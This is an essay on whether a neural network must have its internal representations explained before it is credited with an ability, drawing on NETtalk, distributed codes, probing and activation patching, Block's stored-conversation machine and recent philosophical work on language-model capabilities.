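# Must we understand a neural network's internal representations before crediting it with an ability?

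## What is in dispute, and what a distributed representation is

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, over many examples, until the outputs are mostly right. No programmer writes out the steps, so the people who built the network can watch it read text aloud, play chess or answer questions without being able to say how it does it.

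Researchers disagree about whether to credit a neural network with an ability based on what it does, or to wait until someone can explain how it does it. Crediting an ability means stating that the network has it and acting on that statement, for instance by letting the network do the job unsupervised. A driving examiner takes the first approach, passing a candidate who drives well in traffic without asking about the candidate's brain. A mathematics teacher may take the second, asking for the working behind a page of right answers because the pupil could have copied them.

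Some of the disagreement comes from confusing claims of different strength. Take a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. One person may claim only that it got most of the sounds right on a certain list of 400 words. Another may claim that it has a general ability, which is a claim about words that nobody has tried yet. An ability, or capability, is what a model can reliably do over a stated range of tasks and conditions, so this claim is incomplete until someone states the range (single words or running text, correct spelling or misspelling). A third person may claim that the network understands English spelling. Success on the list does not establish the ability, since the list may have been easy or may have been in the training data. Having the ability does not settle whether the network understands spelling, because specialists disagree about what understanding requires.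 *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who answered thought that a model trained on text alone could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

The evidence also comes in two kinds. Behavioural evidence consists only of a model's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic evidence comes from its internal states and from experiments that change them. Behavioural testing works on any system, including one whose makers keep its internals private, and researchers can compare the scores with human scores. However, the same right answer can come from the ability in question, from memorised test items, or from a shortcut, meaning a cue that gives right answers on the test data but is not what the testers wanted to measure. Varying the test can rule out some of these explanations,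 but it cannot settle which one is correct. Mechanistic work is more direct, but it requires access to the network's connection strengths. According to van Duijn and colleagues, this limits most of it to small models and narrow tasks, except when developers study their own large models.

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished performance, which is what a system does on an occasion, from competence, the inner knowledge or procedure that explains it. Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking when an unhumanlike failure shows a deep difference in capacity and when it is only superficial. A child may fail a test because the wording of the question confused her. Similarly, a language model may assign the highest probability to the right answer but fail to give it in the format the test demands. A system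 can also score well without anything like the competence the testers had in mind. Competence is internal by definition, so whether we equate an ability with competence or with reliable performance partly decides whether a system's internals matter.

Some abilities are defined by their results and others by the process that produces them. A program that regularly beats strong players within the rules can win at chess, whatever goes on inside it. But a report on one's own inner state counts as introspection only if it comes from that state. A model could produce the same words by guessing correctly from general knowledge about models, without introspecting. Many ordinary names for abilities don't make clear which kind is meant. "It can add" may describe a system that looks up sums in a stored table or one that carries digits, and the two give identical answers unless the sum is missing from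 the table.

### One unit per item, or a pattern over many

A neural network would be easier to explain if its parts matched the concepts that people use, but often they do not, because of how networks represent things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representations, in which one unit stands for each entity, with distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities.

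Four speech sounds are enough to show the difference. In the table, 1 means a unit is on and 0 means it is off.

| Sound | Local code (units 1, 2, 3, 4) | Distributed code (units A, B) | Another distributed code (units A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| b | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 1 |
| s | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| z | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 |

The local code needs four units, which anyone can label, while the code on units A and B needs only two. Unit A is on for the voiced sounds, b and z, and unit B is on for the hissing sounds, or fricatives, s and z. Neither unit identifies a sound by itself. As Hinton and colleagues put it, a unit stands for a set of items, and the pattern picks out the item where the sets overlap. Here that item is z, the only sound in both sets. In a code this small, the units that are off also matter, since b is identified by being in A's set but not in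 B's. Ten units can label ten items in a local code, but they have 1,024 different on-off patterns.

The last column shows why this is a problem for anyone examining the inside of a network. It separates the four sounds just as well, but unit C is on for b and s, a pair with no name in phonetics. The fricatives can still be identified, since they are exactly the sounds for which one unit is on and the other off, but a researcher who recorded only unit C would never find this.

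Distributed codes have practical advantages, which give some reason to expect them in trained networks. Suppose that units must encode the position of a point in a space of *k* dimensions, and that each unit turns on whenever the point is within a distance *r* of the unit's centre. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by counting the different patterns of active units as the point moves along a line. For *n* units, accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). If each unit instead covers a small separate zone, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes each unit less precise but multiplies the accuracy of the whole code by 2^5, or 32. This gain disappears if the space contains many points at once.

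Another advantage, which bears directly on abilities, is that a network with distributed representations generalizes to some new cases, rightly or wrongly, without further training. If training changes the connections so that the pattern for "chimpanzee" leads to "likes onions", the similar pattern for "gorilla" will partly activate "likes onions" too.

Damage also affects local and distributed codes differently. In a local code, losing a unit means losing an item. Hinton and colleagues trained a network of 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 meaning units to link 20 letter strings to their meanings, and it reached 99.9 percent correct. When they removed single intermediate units, the network failed 140 of 10,000 tests. The failures were spread over several words, and in 83 of them the network produced the exact meaning of another word.

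LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* separates several meanings of "distributed": an item takes up many units, the units respond broadly and overlap, or the same units or connections serve several items at once. Training does not always produce such codes. The same text describes how Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network with 16 intermediate units on a logic problem, then removed the units one at a time. Some units had fairly local functions, and removing the more local units caused more severe and specific faults. Large language models seem to share units heavily, storing more properties in a layer than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

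### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, an early neural network that converts strings of letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. Its builders first heard what it could do and then tried to find out how it did it. English spelling makes the task awkward. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". Commercial systems of the time kept a table of common and irregular words and applied rules to the rest, but NETtalk had neither a table nor rules.

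It has three layers. The input layer contains seven groups of 29 units, 203 in all. Each group encodes one letter locally, with a unit for every letter of the alphabet and three more for punctuation and word boundaries. Text moves through this seven-letter window one letter at a time, and at each step the network must give the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. The output layer has 26 units, of which 21 represent features of articulation, such as voicing, and five represent stress and syllable boundaries. A phoneme is therefore a pattern over the output units, much as in the A–B code above. The 80 hidden units lie between these two layers. They have no direct contact with the text or the speech, and the designers gave them no meaning. The whole network has 18,629 adjustable connection strengths, called weights.

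Training began from small random weights. After each word, the back-propagation algorithm compared the output with the correct phonemes, passed the error backwards through the layers and adjusted every weight slightly to reduce it. One training text was a transcript of 1,024 words of a first-grader's informal speech. After 50 passes through it, the network got 95 percent of the phonemes right. Without further training, it got 78 percent right on 439 more words from the same child. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the 1,000 most common words of a pocket dictionary, got 98 percent right on those words and 77 percent on the full dictionary of 20,012 words. The full dictionary included the 1,000 training words, so the score on new words alone must have been a little lower. Five passes through the full dictionary raised the score on it to 90 percent. Notes on the NETtalk data at ibiblio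 describe a later, unpublished run with an eleven-letter window, in which the network trained on 18,000 words until it got about 94 percent of the phonemes right, then got 92 percent right on the remaining 2,000 words.

These are percentages of phonemes. If errors fell independently, a network with 78 percent of phonemes right would get a five-phoneme word entirely right less than a third of the time. Whether it "could pronounce English" in 1987 therefore depends a good deal on whether one counts phonemes or words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also listened to the output by feeding it to a commercial speech synthesiser, bypassing the part that normally converts letters to sounds. Early in training, the network produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. Then word boundaries appeared and the output resembled made-up words. Within ten passes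 through the text, the speech was understandable.

They considered whether the network had simply memorised its words. Its score on new words was evidence against this, and so was its tolerance of damage. Random changes to the weights of up to 0.5 in either direction did little harm, so each weight needs only about four bits of precision, and the 80-unit network holds about 80,000 bits. The dictionary takes nearly 2,000,000 bits, so the network could not have stored it by rote. This argument is weaker for the thousand-word list, which would take roughly 100,000 bits at the same rate, so the case against memorisation there depends on the test on new words.

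None of this required anyone to know what the hidden units did. Churchland and Sejnowski later wrote in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990) that the network "does not leave an explanation of its travels through weight space". To find an explanation, the researchers recorded the hidden units of a network that already scored 95 percent on the thousand words. They worked with 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter "c" with the sound /k/. For each one, they averaged each hidden unit's activity over all the cases in the training words, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering procedure then grouped the lists that lay closest together and joined those groups into larger ones until they formed a tree.

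The deepest split in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowel correspondences grouped mainly by letter, while the consonant correspondences grouped more by similarity of sound, so that /p/ and /b/ lay close together. Recording single units would not have yielded this tree. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input, and most of them took part in more than one regularity. A few were easy to describe, including one that responded only to vowels. But when Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights, the weights were completely different and they could not find units in different networks with the same function. The tree was nearly the same in all three. The division into vowels and consonants was a property of patterns of activity across the layer, which Churchland and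 Sejnowski described as neither local nor completely distributed.

So the network could already do the pronunciation task when its representation was analyzed. The accuracy figures came from comparing its outputs with phonetic transcriptions, and the tree did not change them.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Researchers now call the activity levels in that analysis activations. An activation is the number a unit takes on while the network processes an input. In NETtalk, each unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A layer's activations form a vector, so each letter in its context puts NETtalk's hidden layer at one point in a space of 80 dimensions. Language models use much longer vectors, and each layer adds its result to the previous layer's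 vector instead of replacing that vector: *h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁), where *h*ₗ is the vector after layer *l* and *F*ₗ is what that layer computes. A feature is a direction in such a space, or some other internal variable, that researchers take to represent a property.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. Unlike clustering, probing starts from a property the researcher has chosen. To probe NETtalk for vowels, one would collect hidden-layer vectors, label each "vowel" or "consonant", fit a weighted sum with a cut-off that separates the two, and test it on fresh vectors. Van Duijn and colleagues give two cautions. The first is that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading what the network has already computed. In the A–C code in the table, for example, no weighted sum of A and C separates the fricatives, which have one unit on,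 from the other two sounds, which have both on or both off. A more flexible probe can separate them, but it does so by combining A and C in a way that the network itself may never use. The second caution is that a network may not use information that a probe can read from it. Churchland and Sejnowski describe a related mistake, in which a unit's function is inferred from what it responds to. A network trained to compute the curvature of surfaces from shaded pictures developed hidden units that responded best to bars and edges, much like cells in the visual cortex that many scientists had taken for edge detectors, but the units' function in the network was not to detect edges. Learning what a unit does requires looking at where its output goes as well as what excites it.

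An intervention addresses this by changing an internal state on purpose, to see whether the output changes as an interpretation predicts. Researchers may switch a component off, push the activations along a direction that a probe has found, or copy activations from one run into another, which they call activation patching. Van Duijn and colleagues use the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". In a clean run the model completes the sentence correctly. In a corrupted run, noise added to the word "Eiffel" spoils the answer. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation restored from the clean run, and calculates

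effect = (*P*(patched) − *P*(corrupted)) / (*P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)),

where *P* is the probability of "Paris" in each run. If the three probabilities were 0.7 patched, 0.1 corrupted and 0.9 clean, the effect would be 0.75: restoring that one component would have recovered three quarters of what the noise destroyed. A small effect is harder to interpret. In the word-meaning network of Hinton and colleagues, removing an intermediate unit cost little even though every such unit helped to represent many words.

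"Understanding a representation" can mean at least three things. First, it can mean reading a property from the activations, as the tree did for NETtalk's vowels and consonants. Second, it can mean showing that the network uses the property. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not test that, because they damaged the weights at random rather than targeting the distinction between vowels and consonants. Third, it can mean accounting for the whole computation from input to output. Current work does this by identifying a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a procedure. A circuit is called faithful if the model performs as well with everything outside the circuit switched off, and complete if it includes every pathway the model uses for the task. One of the best-known circuits, the induction head, continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears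 again, the circuit finds the earlier A and copies B. Another circuit, in a small language model, uses 26 components to identify which person named in a sentence is the indirect object.

How hard the demand for understanding before credit is to meet depends on what "understanding" means. If it means reading a property from the network's internal representations, NETtalk met the demand in the same paper that reported its scores. If it means understanding the whole computation, very few abilities of present language models would meet it. Van Duijn and colleagues compared the evidence on language understanding, models of the world, reasoning about other minds, self-knowledge and consciousness, and found that behavioural evidence dominates in every case.

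## The arguments for and against waiting for an explanation

Anyone who wants to wait for an explanation before crediting an ability needs a reason to distrust even a large number of right answers. The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond alike to every possible input, and one could be fully intelligent while the other was not intelligent at all.

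### Block's stored conversations

Block argued against a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first repaired the view. Judges can be gullible, and a program of about two hundred lines by Joseph Weizenbaum fooled people for short periods by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question. So Block dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because a paralysed person is still intelligent. On the repaired view, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks has conversational intelligence.

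Block imagined a team writing down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. The list is finite, since people type at a limited speed. When the judge types a sentence, a machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. But it only looks things up, and Block held that whatever intelligence its answers show belongs to the people who wrote the list. If the machine has this capacity but no intelligence of its own, then no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence.

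Block distinguished psychologism from the claim that only human-like processing counts as intelligent. Psychologism excludes some kinds of processing without requiring any particular kind. He imagined that we met Martians, traded with them, enjoyed their films, and then learned that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent.

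The best reply is that Block's machine would be too large to build. With ten sensible continuations at each of 100 exchanges, it would have to store 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block accepted this, but answered that a claim about what intelligence is must also hold for machines that are possible only in principle. That is a fair answer about the concept, but it gives little help to someone judging an actual network, whose storage has a known limit. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used such a limit to argue that NETtalk's weights could not hold the whole dictionary.

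The answer also depends on the ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, write that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle sums missing from the table. Block's reason is different, because his table has no gaps for a tester to find. How a model works inside is decisive only if its table is complete and the ability is defined partly by the process used.

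### Right and wrong answers that mislead

A more ordinary argument for waiting rests on Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. A score, good or bad, does not establish whether a system has the underlying competence. Firestone advised comparing people and machines under matched constraints before drawing conclusions about either.

Researchers can follow that advice by improving their tests as well as by looking inside the model, and better tests have settled some disputes. Millière and Rathkopf describe one over how well language models make a verb agree with a distant subject when clauses are nested inside other clauses. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did this better than models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as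 well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment. Hu and Frank found that models often look worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to them. The question also tests the additional skill of giving verdicts about grammar.

Neither correction required anyone to interpret an internal state. But better tests cannot exclude rival explanations that nobody has thought of. Each new test separates the ability from the shortcut its designer had in mind. Confidence therefore grows as tests rule out more plausible shortcuts, but how many remain is a matter of judgement.

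### Trusting a new case

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann think that this judgement leaves users without the help they need. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. The model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, but another model could get the same score through shortcuts. A record on similar real cases would be more useful, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify. Queloz and Beckmann infer that the doctor needs to know about something that persists in the model from case to case, namely the process that produces its answers.

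Suppose a doctor refuses to say that a machine "understands" anything and asks only which properties of its process would justify trusting its diagnosis. She might ask whether its answers depend on the causes of the disease, whether they stay the same when the question changes in irrelevant ways, whether the diagnosis fits what the model predicts about the course of the illness, or whether the model has compressed many cases into a rule. Philosophers have proposed each of these properties as the mark of understanding. In what they call the reintroduction argument, Queloz and Beckmann therefore conclude that people who insist that language models only match patterns must either stop sorting trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones or bring back the concept of understanding under another name.

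A medical example illustrates what examining a model's internal representations can add. Researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's leading answer was visual disturbances. The researchers traced a route from the prompt to that answer through a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that fits both the symptoms and the answer. The answer alone would not have shown this, because the model could have reached it directly from the words of the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a biliary disorder.

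The obvious reply is that this, too, is a record of a past case. Queloz and Beckmann accept that it justifies trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. They also list ways in which a sound mechanism can fail to produce a right answer:

- it may stay inactive on an unfamiliar input;
- it may work from a wrong reading of the situation, as they think happened in a model of taxi routes;
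- other mechanisms may outweigh it;
- the model may have too little computation to use it.

Finding the mechanism in earlier cases therefore does not guarantee that it produces the answer in a new one. The doctor still has to reason from old cases to her own, unless someone inspects the model while it answers her question. She could also check most of the marks of understanding by changing the question and comparing the answers. Queloz and Beckmann accept that such tests give some indication of understanding, though not conclusive evidence.

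Their argument supports seeking mechanistic evidence better than it supports withholding all credit until that evidence arrives. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its mechanisms are) from its hold (how reliably those mechanisms control the output). Shallow understanding with a firm hold and deep understanding with a weak hold can both produce uneven scores, so the two are hard to tell apart from scores alone. The difference matters to a developer because a model with no sound mechanism needs further basic training, while a model that has one but fails to use it may need only adjustment after that training.

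Queloz and Beckmann also warn that researchers who look inside a model can wrongly withhold credit. One mistake, which they call the localisation fallacy, is to find the circuit behind some correct answers, see that it is inactive during others, and conclude that the others have no sound basis. This doesn't follow, because models often have several circuits for one task. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2, an older language model, twenty times and kept finding sufficient circuits that overlapped little. The other mistake, the heuristic exclusion fallacy, is to conclude that a model lacks understanding because it uses a crude rule of thumb. Several such rules may correct one another's errors and together form a reliable method.

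### Structure and separable beliefs

An older debate was about whether distributed representations can support certain abilities at all. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity, and held that it needs an explanation because we never meet people who can think only one of the two. They proposed that the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and that mental processes respond to those parts and positions, as a grammar does. In a network, they argued, active units excite one another but do not combine into structured wholes. A network might learn both sentences, but nothing in its design would prevent it from learning only one. They concluded that networks are either wrong as accounts of thought or a way of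 building a system of structured symbols, in which case the explanation lies in the symbols.

Paul Smolensky replied that a distributed pattern can have parts without giving each part its own units. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990) he described a method, which a small example can show. Let two numbers stand for each person, John = (2, 1) and Mary = (1, 2), and two for each role, lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1). To put a person in a role, multiply each of the person's numbers by each of the role's:

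- John as lover: (2, 2, 1, 1)
- Mary as loved: (1, −1, 2, −2)
- the sum, "John loves Mary": (3, 1, 3, −1)

Swapping the roles gives (3, −1, 3, 1) for "Mary loves John". The same four units represent both thoughts, and no unit is reserved for John or for the lover. Yet we can recover the parts. In (3, 1, 3, −1), the pattern for "John loves Mary", half the sum of the first two numbers is 2 and half the sum of the last two is 1, so the lover is (2, 1), which is John. Half the differences are 1 and 2, so the one loved is (1, 2), which is Mary.

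Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that in such a code John's pattern is not actually present while the network has the thought. They argued that a mathematician can extract the pattern, but only the sum is active, and an absent part cannot cause anything. This is close to the earlier caution about probes, but an experimenter can now test whether a network uses the recoverable part by replacing John's contribution to the sum with another person's and checking whether later answers change accordingly. The debate therefore gives no general reason to deny abilities to distributed networks. It does identify a range of related cases that any claim of ability should cover, since a network that handles "John loves Mary" but fails on "Mary loves John" lacks the ability most people would have credited to it.

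William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a different worry in *Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Everyday explanation requires beliefs and desires to be separate states that can each cause behaviour. We can say that Alice went to the office because she wanted to see her e-mail and not because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even if she had both desires. Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights were different throughout, and no particular weight or unit stored the additional fact. They argued that because networks like these store all their information in the same weights, it makes no sense to ask which stored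 fact caused a given output. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them.

Critics replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for separate beliefs at the level of weights and units, where nobody should expect them. NETtalk's weights differed completely from one training run to the next, but its patterns of activity divided into vowels and consonants every time. Separate beliefs might likewise exist as patterns of activity or as directions. The argument is also conditional on a claim about how human memory works, and if that claim is true, people fail the same requirement. This is awkward for anyone who would use the argument to deny abilities to machines, because most of us would sooner give up the requirement than stop crediting people with knowing that dogs have fur.

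### The case for crediting first

The most common argument against waiting is that we don't wait for an explanation with people or animals. We credit a colleague with speaking French after hearing her speak it, and a dog with being able to find its way home after it does so, though we know almost nothing about either brain. On this view, if behaviour is good enough evidence for them, it is arbitrary to demand more from a machine merely because it is a machine. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that everyone already relies on behaviour to judge whether other people understand, because nobody can observe the mental states that make up another person's understanding.

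The best reply is that when we judge people's abilities, we rely on more than the behaviour we see. Millière and Rathkopf note that psychological experiments on people depend on background assumptions about how people typically work, and that nobody has shown these to hold for language models. One such assumption is that related skills go together, so that a person who can explain a rule can usually follow it. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. It then rhymed "out" with "soft" when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, yet correctly answered that these words do not rhyme when asked. A teacher who heard a pupil explain the scheme correctly could reasonably have skipped the other two questions, but with a model, each skill needs its own evidence. That evidence can still be behavioural, as it was in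 this experiment, so the reply limits what one success proves but does not show that we must explain a model's internal representations before crediting it with an ability.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues against the demand for interpretability on two grounds. First, people who call for "interpretable" or "explainable" systems mean different things by those words, and often nothing exact, so their demand sets no condition that anyone could check. Second, they usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as accurate or non-discriminatory decisions, which they could pursue in other ways, for instance by comparing a system's error rates across groups of people. Queloz and Beckmann list Krishnan among the "indifferentists", who think it matters little how a model reaches its outputs so long as the outputs are good.

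The charge of vagueness is fair against many demands for explanation, but not against those that specify a successful probe, a successful intervention or a faithful circuit. Queloz and Beckmann require that a sound mechanism be present, become active on the case at hand, apply correctly to it, and control the output. Krishnan's point about other means is harder to answer. If the doctor could reliably forecast the model's errors in some other way, the case for insisting on a mechanism would be much weaker, but no such forecast exists for unusual patients.

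A further objection to waiting comes from neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues argued that researchers cannot work out what a pattern of neural activity is for until they have carefully described what the animal does. The same neurons could take part in many behaviours, and different circuits could produce the same behaviour, so recordings alone do not reveal which computation the activity serves. They cited the vision scientist David Marr, who compared studying only neurons to understand perception with studying only feathers to understand flight. Applied to neural networks, the argument implies that researchers must know what a network does before they can interpret its internal states, so at least some knowledge of its abilities must come before an explanation.

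The preeclampsia example fits this well, because nobody could have labelled that feature, or seen why "decreased appetite" was a telling change, without already knowing that the model could suggest sensible symptoms and what a doctor would suggest. But a defender of waiting can accept all of this and reply that the explanation is needed only for crediting the model with a general ability, which is a stronger claim than saying it gets a set of cases right. On this view, researchers study the model's behaviour first, then use the explanation to decide how far to extend the results.

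In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised doubts about whether the explanation would come at all. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know how this chip works down to its transistors, but Jonas and Kording studied it as a neuroscientist would study a brain. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. These transistors carried out simple operations that the game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call them, for example, Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, analysed the wiring, and searched for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. The methods found plenty of structure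 but fell far short of the engineers' account of how the chip processes information.

The chip could run Donkey Kong even though these methods failed to explain how, so a failed explanation is poor evidence that an ability is missing. But the study also undermines the hope that examining a network's internals will settle disputes about its abilities, because a method can return neat results that are wrong about function. The best reply is that researchers can intervene on a network far more precisely than by disabling one part at a time, for example with activation patching. That makes errors easier to catch, but a network doesn't come with an engineer's account to check the results against, as the chip did.

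### Positions in between

Several philosophers have tried to say when an ability claim is justified without requiring a full explanation or ruling one out. Of these, van Dijk and colleagues are the most willing to credit an ability before it has been explained. They hold that we attribute beliefs and understanding because doing so helps us predict behaviour and get things done. When someone runs towards a bus stop, assuming that she wants to catch the bus lets us predict that she will wave to the driver, and no biophysical model of her brain would be as useful. Similarly, a user who treats a language model as knowing some things and confusing others can word requests better and anticipate errors. On this view, asking whether the model "really" understands adds nothing to asking whether the attribution is useful.

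Van Dijk and colleagues still think research into mechanisms is useful, for other purposes and at another level of description. They also accept that scientists may hold back from crediting a model with an ability when everyday users do not, since a scientific explanation should be simple, wide in scope and consistent with accepted theories, as well as useful for prediction. But their view has a built-in weakness, because it makes an attribution only as good as its predictions. Someone who credited GPT-4o with understanding rhyme would have predicted the poem wrongly. Where such errors are common, a pragmatist has practical reasons to study the model's internal representations.

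In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) think it reasonable to attribute some mental states and capacities by default to a system that holds coherent conversations and shows knowledge of many topics, until someone produces evidence that defeats the attribution. They examine two kinds of argument meant to defeat it. One is that the system fails on variations of a task that it would handle if it had the general capacity, so the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of reasoning but think people apply it too quickly, because a failure may have another cause. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, so a model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry" may be working from "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. People also make systematic errors. Many answer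 "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason.

The other kind of attempt to defeat an attribution of ability appeals to how a model works or came about, for example that it only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such a description defeats the attribution only if the two compete and the description explains the behaviour better. Often they don't compete. A neuron-by-neuron account of a person adding up a bill does not show that she isn't adding, and predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task. The low-level description also applies equally to every output, so it does not help predict which tasks the model will fail.

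They do allow an exception when a model reports conscious experiences, because its training on human reports of such experiences may fully explain what it says without supposing that it has them. This challenges their default elsewhere, because the training text also contains signs of many other abilities, including explanations, proofs and expressions of doubt. They would keep the default for knowledge, belief and desire, which they think can be understood in undemanding terms, and be more cautious about consciousness. For practical abilities, the default seems most reasonable when the output is hard to produce without the ability. Getting a new proof right, for example, is harder than imitating the tone of one.

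Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition of ability that makes more exact demands. They begin with an imaginary expert called Kevin, who separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin fails in bad light, he still has the ability. If he succeeds because he has memorised these particular vases, or because he is really sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones, he may not have it. So neither failing nor succeeding, even reliably, is decisive. Their definition, in slightly simplified form, is:

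A model is able to do *X* if and only if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at *X* across the test questions whenever aiming at *X* is the best explanation of that output.

For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing words from the probabilities the model produces. The clause about aiming takes the place of "if it tried" in ordinary talk of ability, and Harding and Sharadin leave open whether a model tries to do anything. They propose a behavioural test for aiming. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the tester can replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, or ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", which should not. If the prompt had begun with an instruction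 to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, so the correct answer to the original question would be no evidence that the model was adding.

The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and calculates the success rate from the rest. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, aims at the task on 600 and gets 570 of those right. Its success rate is then 95 percent instead of 57 percent. The same rule would give 95 percent to a model that aimed at the task on only 20 questions and got 19 right. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model aims at the task on only a narrow range of questions. They suggest that the conditions for success in such cases might include facts about the model's internal states, such as whether it represents a certain property of the input.

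Harding and Sharadin name other cases where the behavioural test fails. It cannot separate two capacities that produce the same outputs under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there is nothing to hold constant. And behaviour never fully determines what best explains it. They therefore hold that whether to look inside a model depends on the ability in question, which fits the distinction between abilities defined by result and those defined by process better than a blanket rule would. They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in one setting. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has already seen can safely employ him to spot forgeries. Conversely, a model behind a perfect filter for dangerous answers keeps the general ability to produce them, even though the filtered system cannot.

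Researchers who look inside a model may find a method unlike any that people use. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Millière and Rathkopf warn against denying that the model has an ability for this reason, a mistake they call mechanistic chauvinism. It is one of two forms of anthropocentric bias, the habit of holding models to human standards without a good reason. They think the method should be judged by whether it is general and flexible. A model could, for example, add by an unfamiliar procedure and do it better than people. They expect the objection that human thought is the only clear example we have, and reply that it can guide the search for abilities without setting the conditions for having them.

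The other form of bias, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model's failure always means that it lacks the competence. Millière and Rathkopf discuss failures caused by limits on computation, as well as by demands that the test adds by accident. Geiping and colleagues built a model that refines its internal state a chosen number of times before answering. It was asked to fill a gap in a sentence about a person who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model preferred "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds, with the same weights throughout. Competing processes can also hide a competence. In some small networks, a general method for a task exists for a while before the network stops giving memorised answers that interfere with it.

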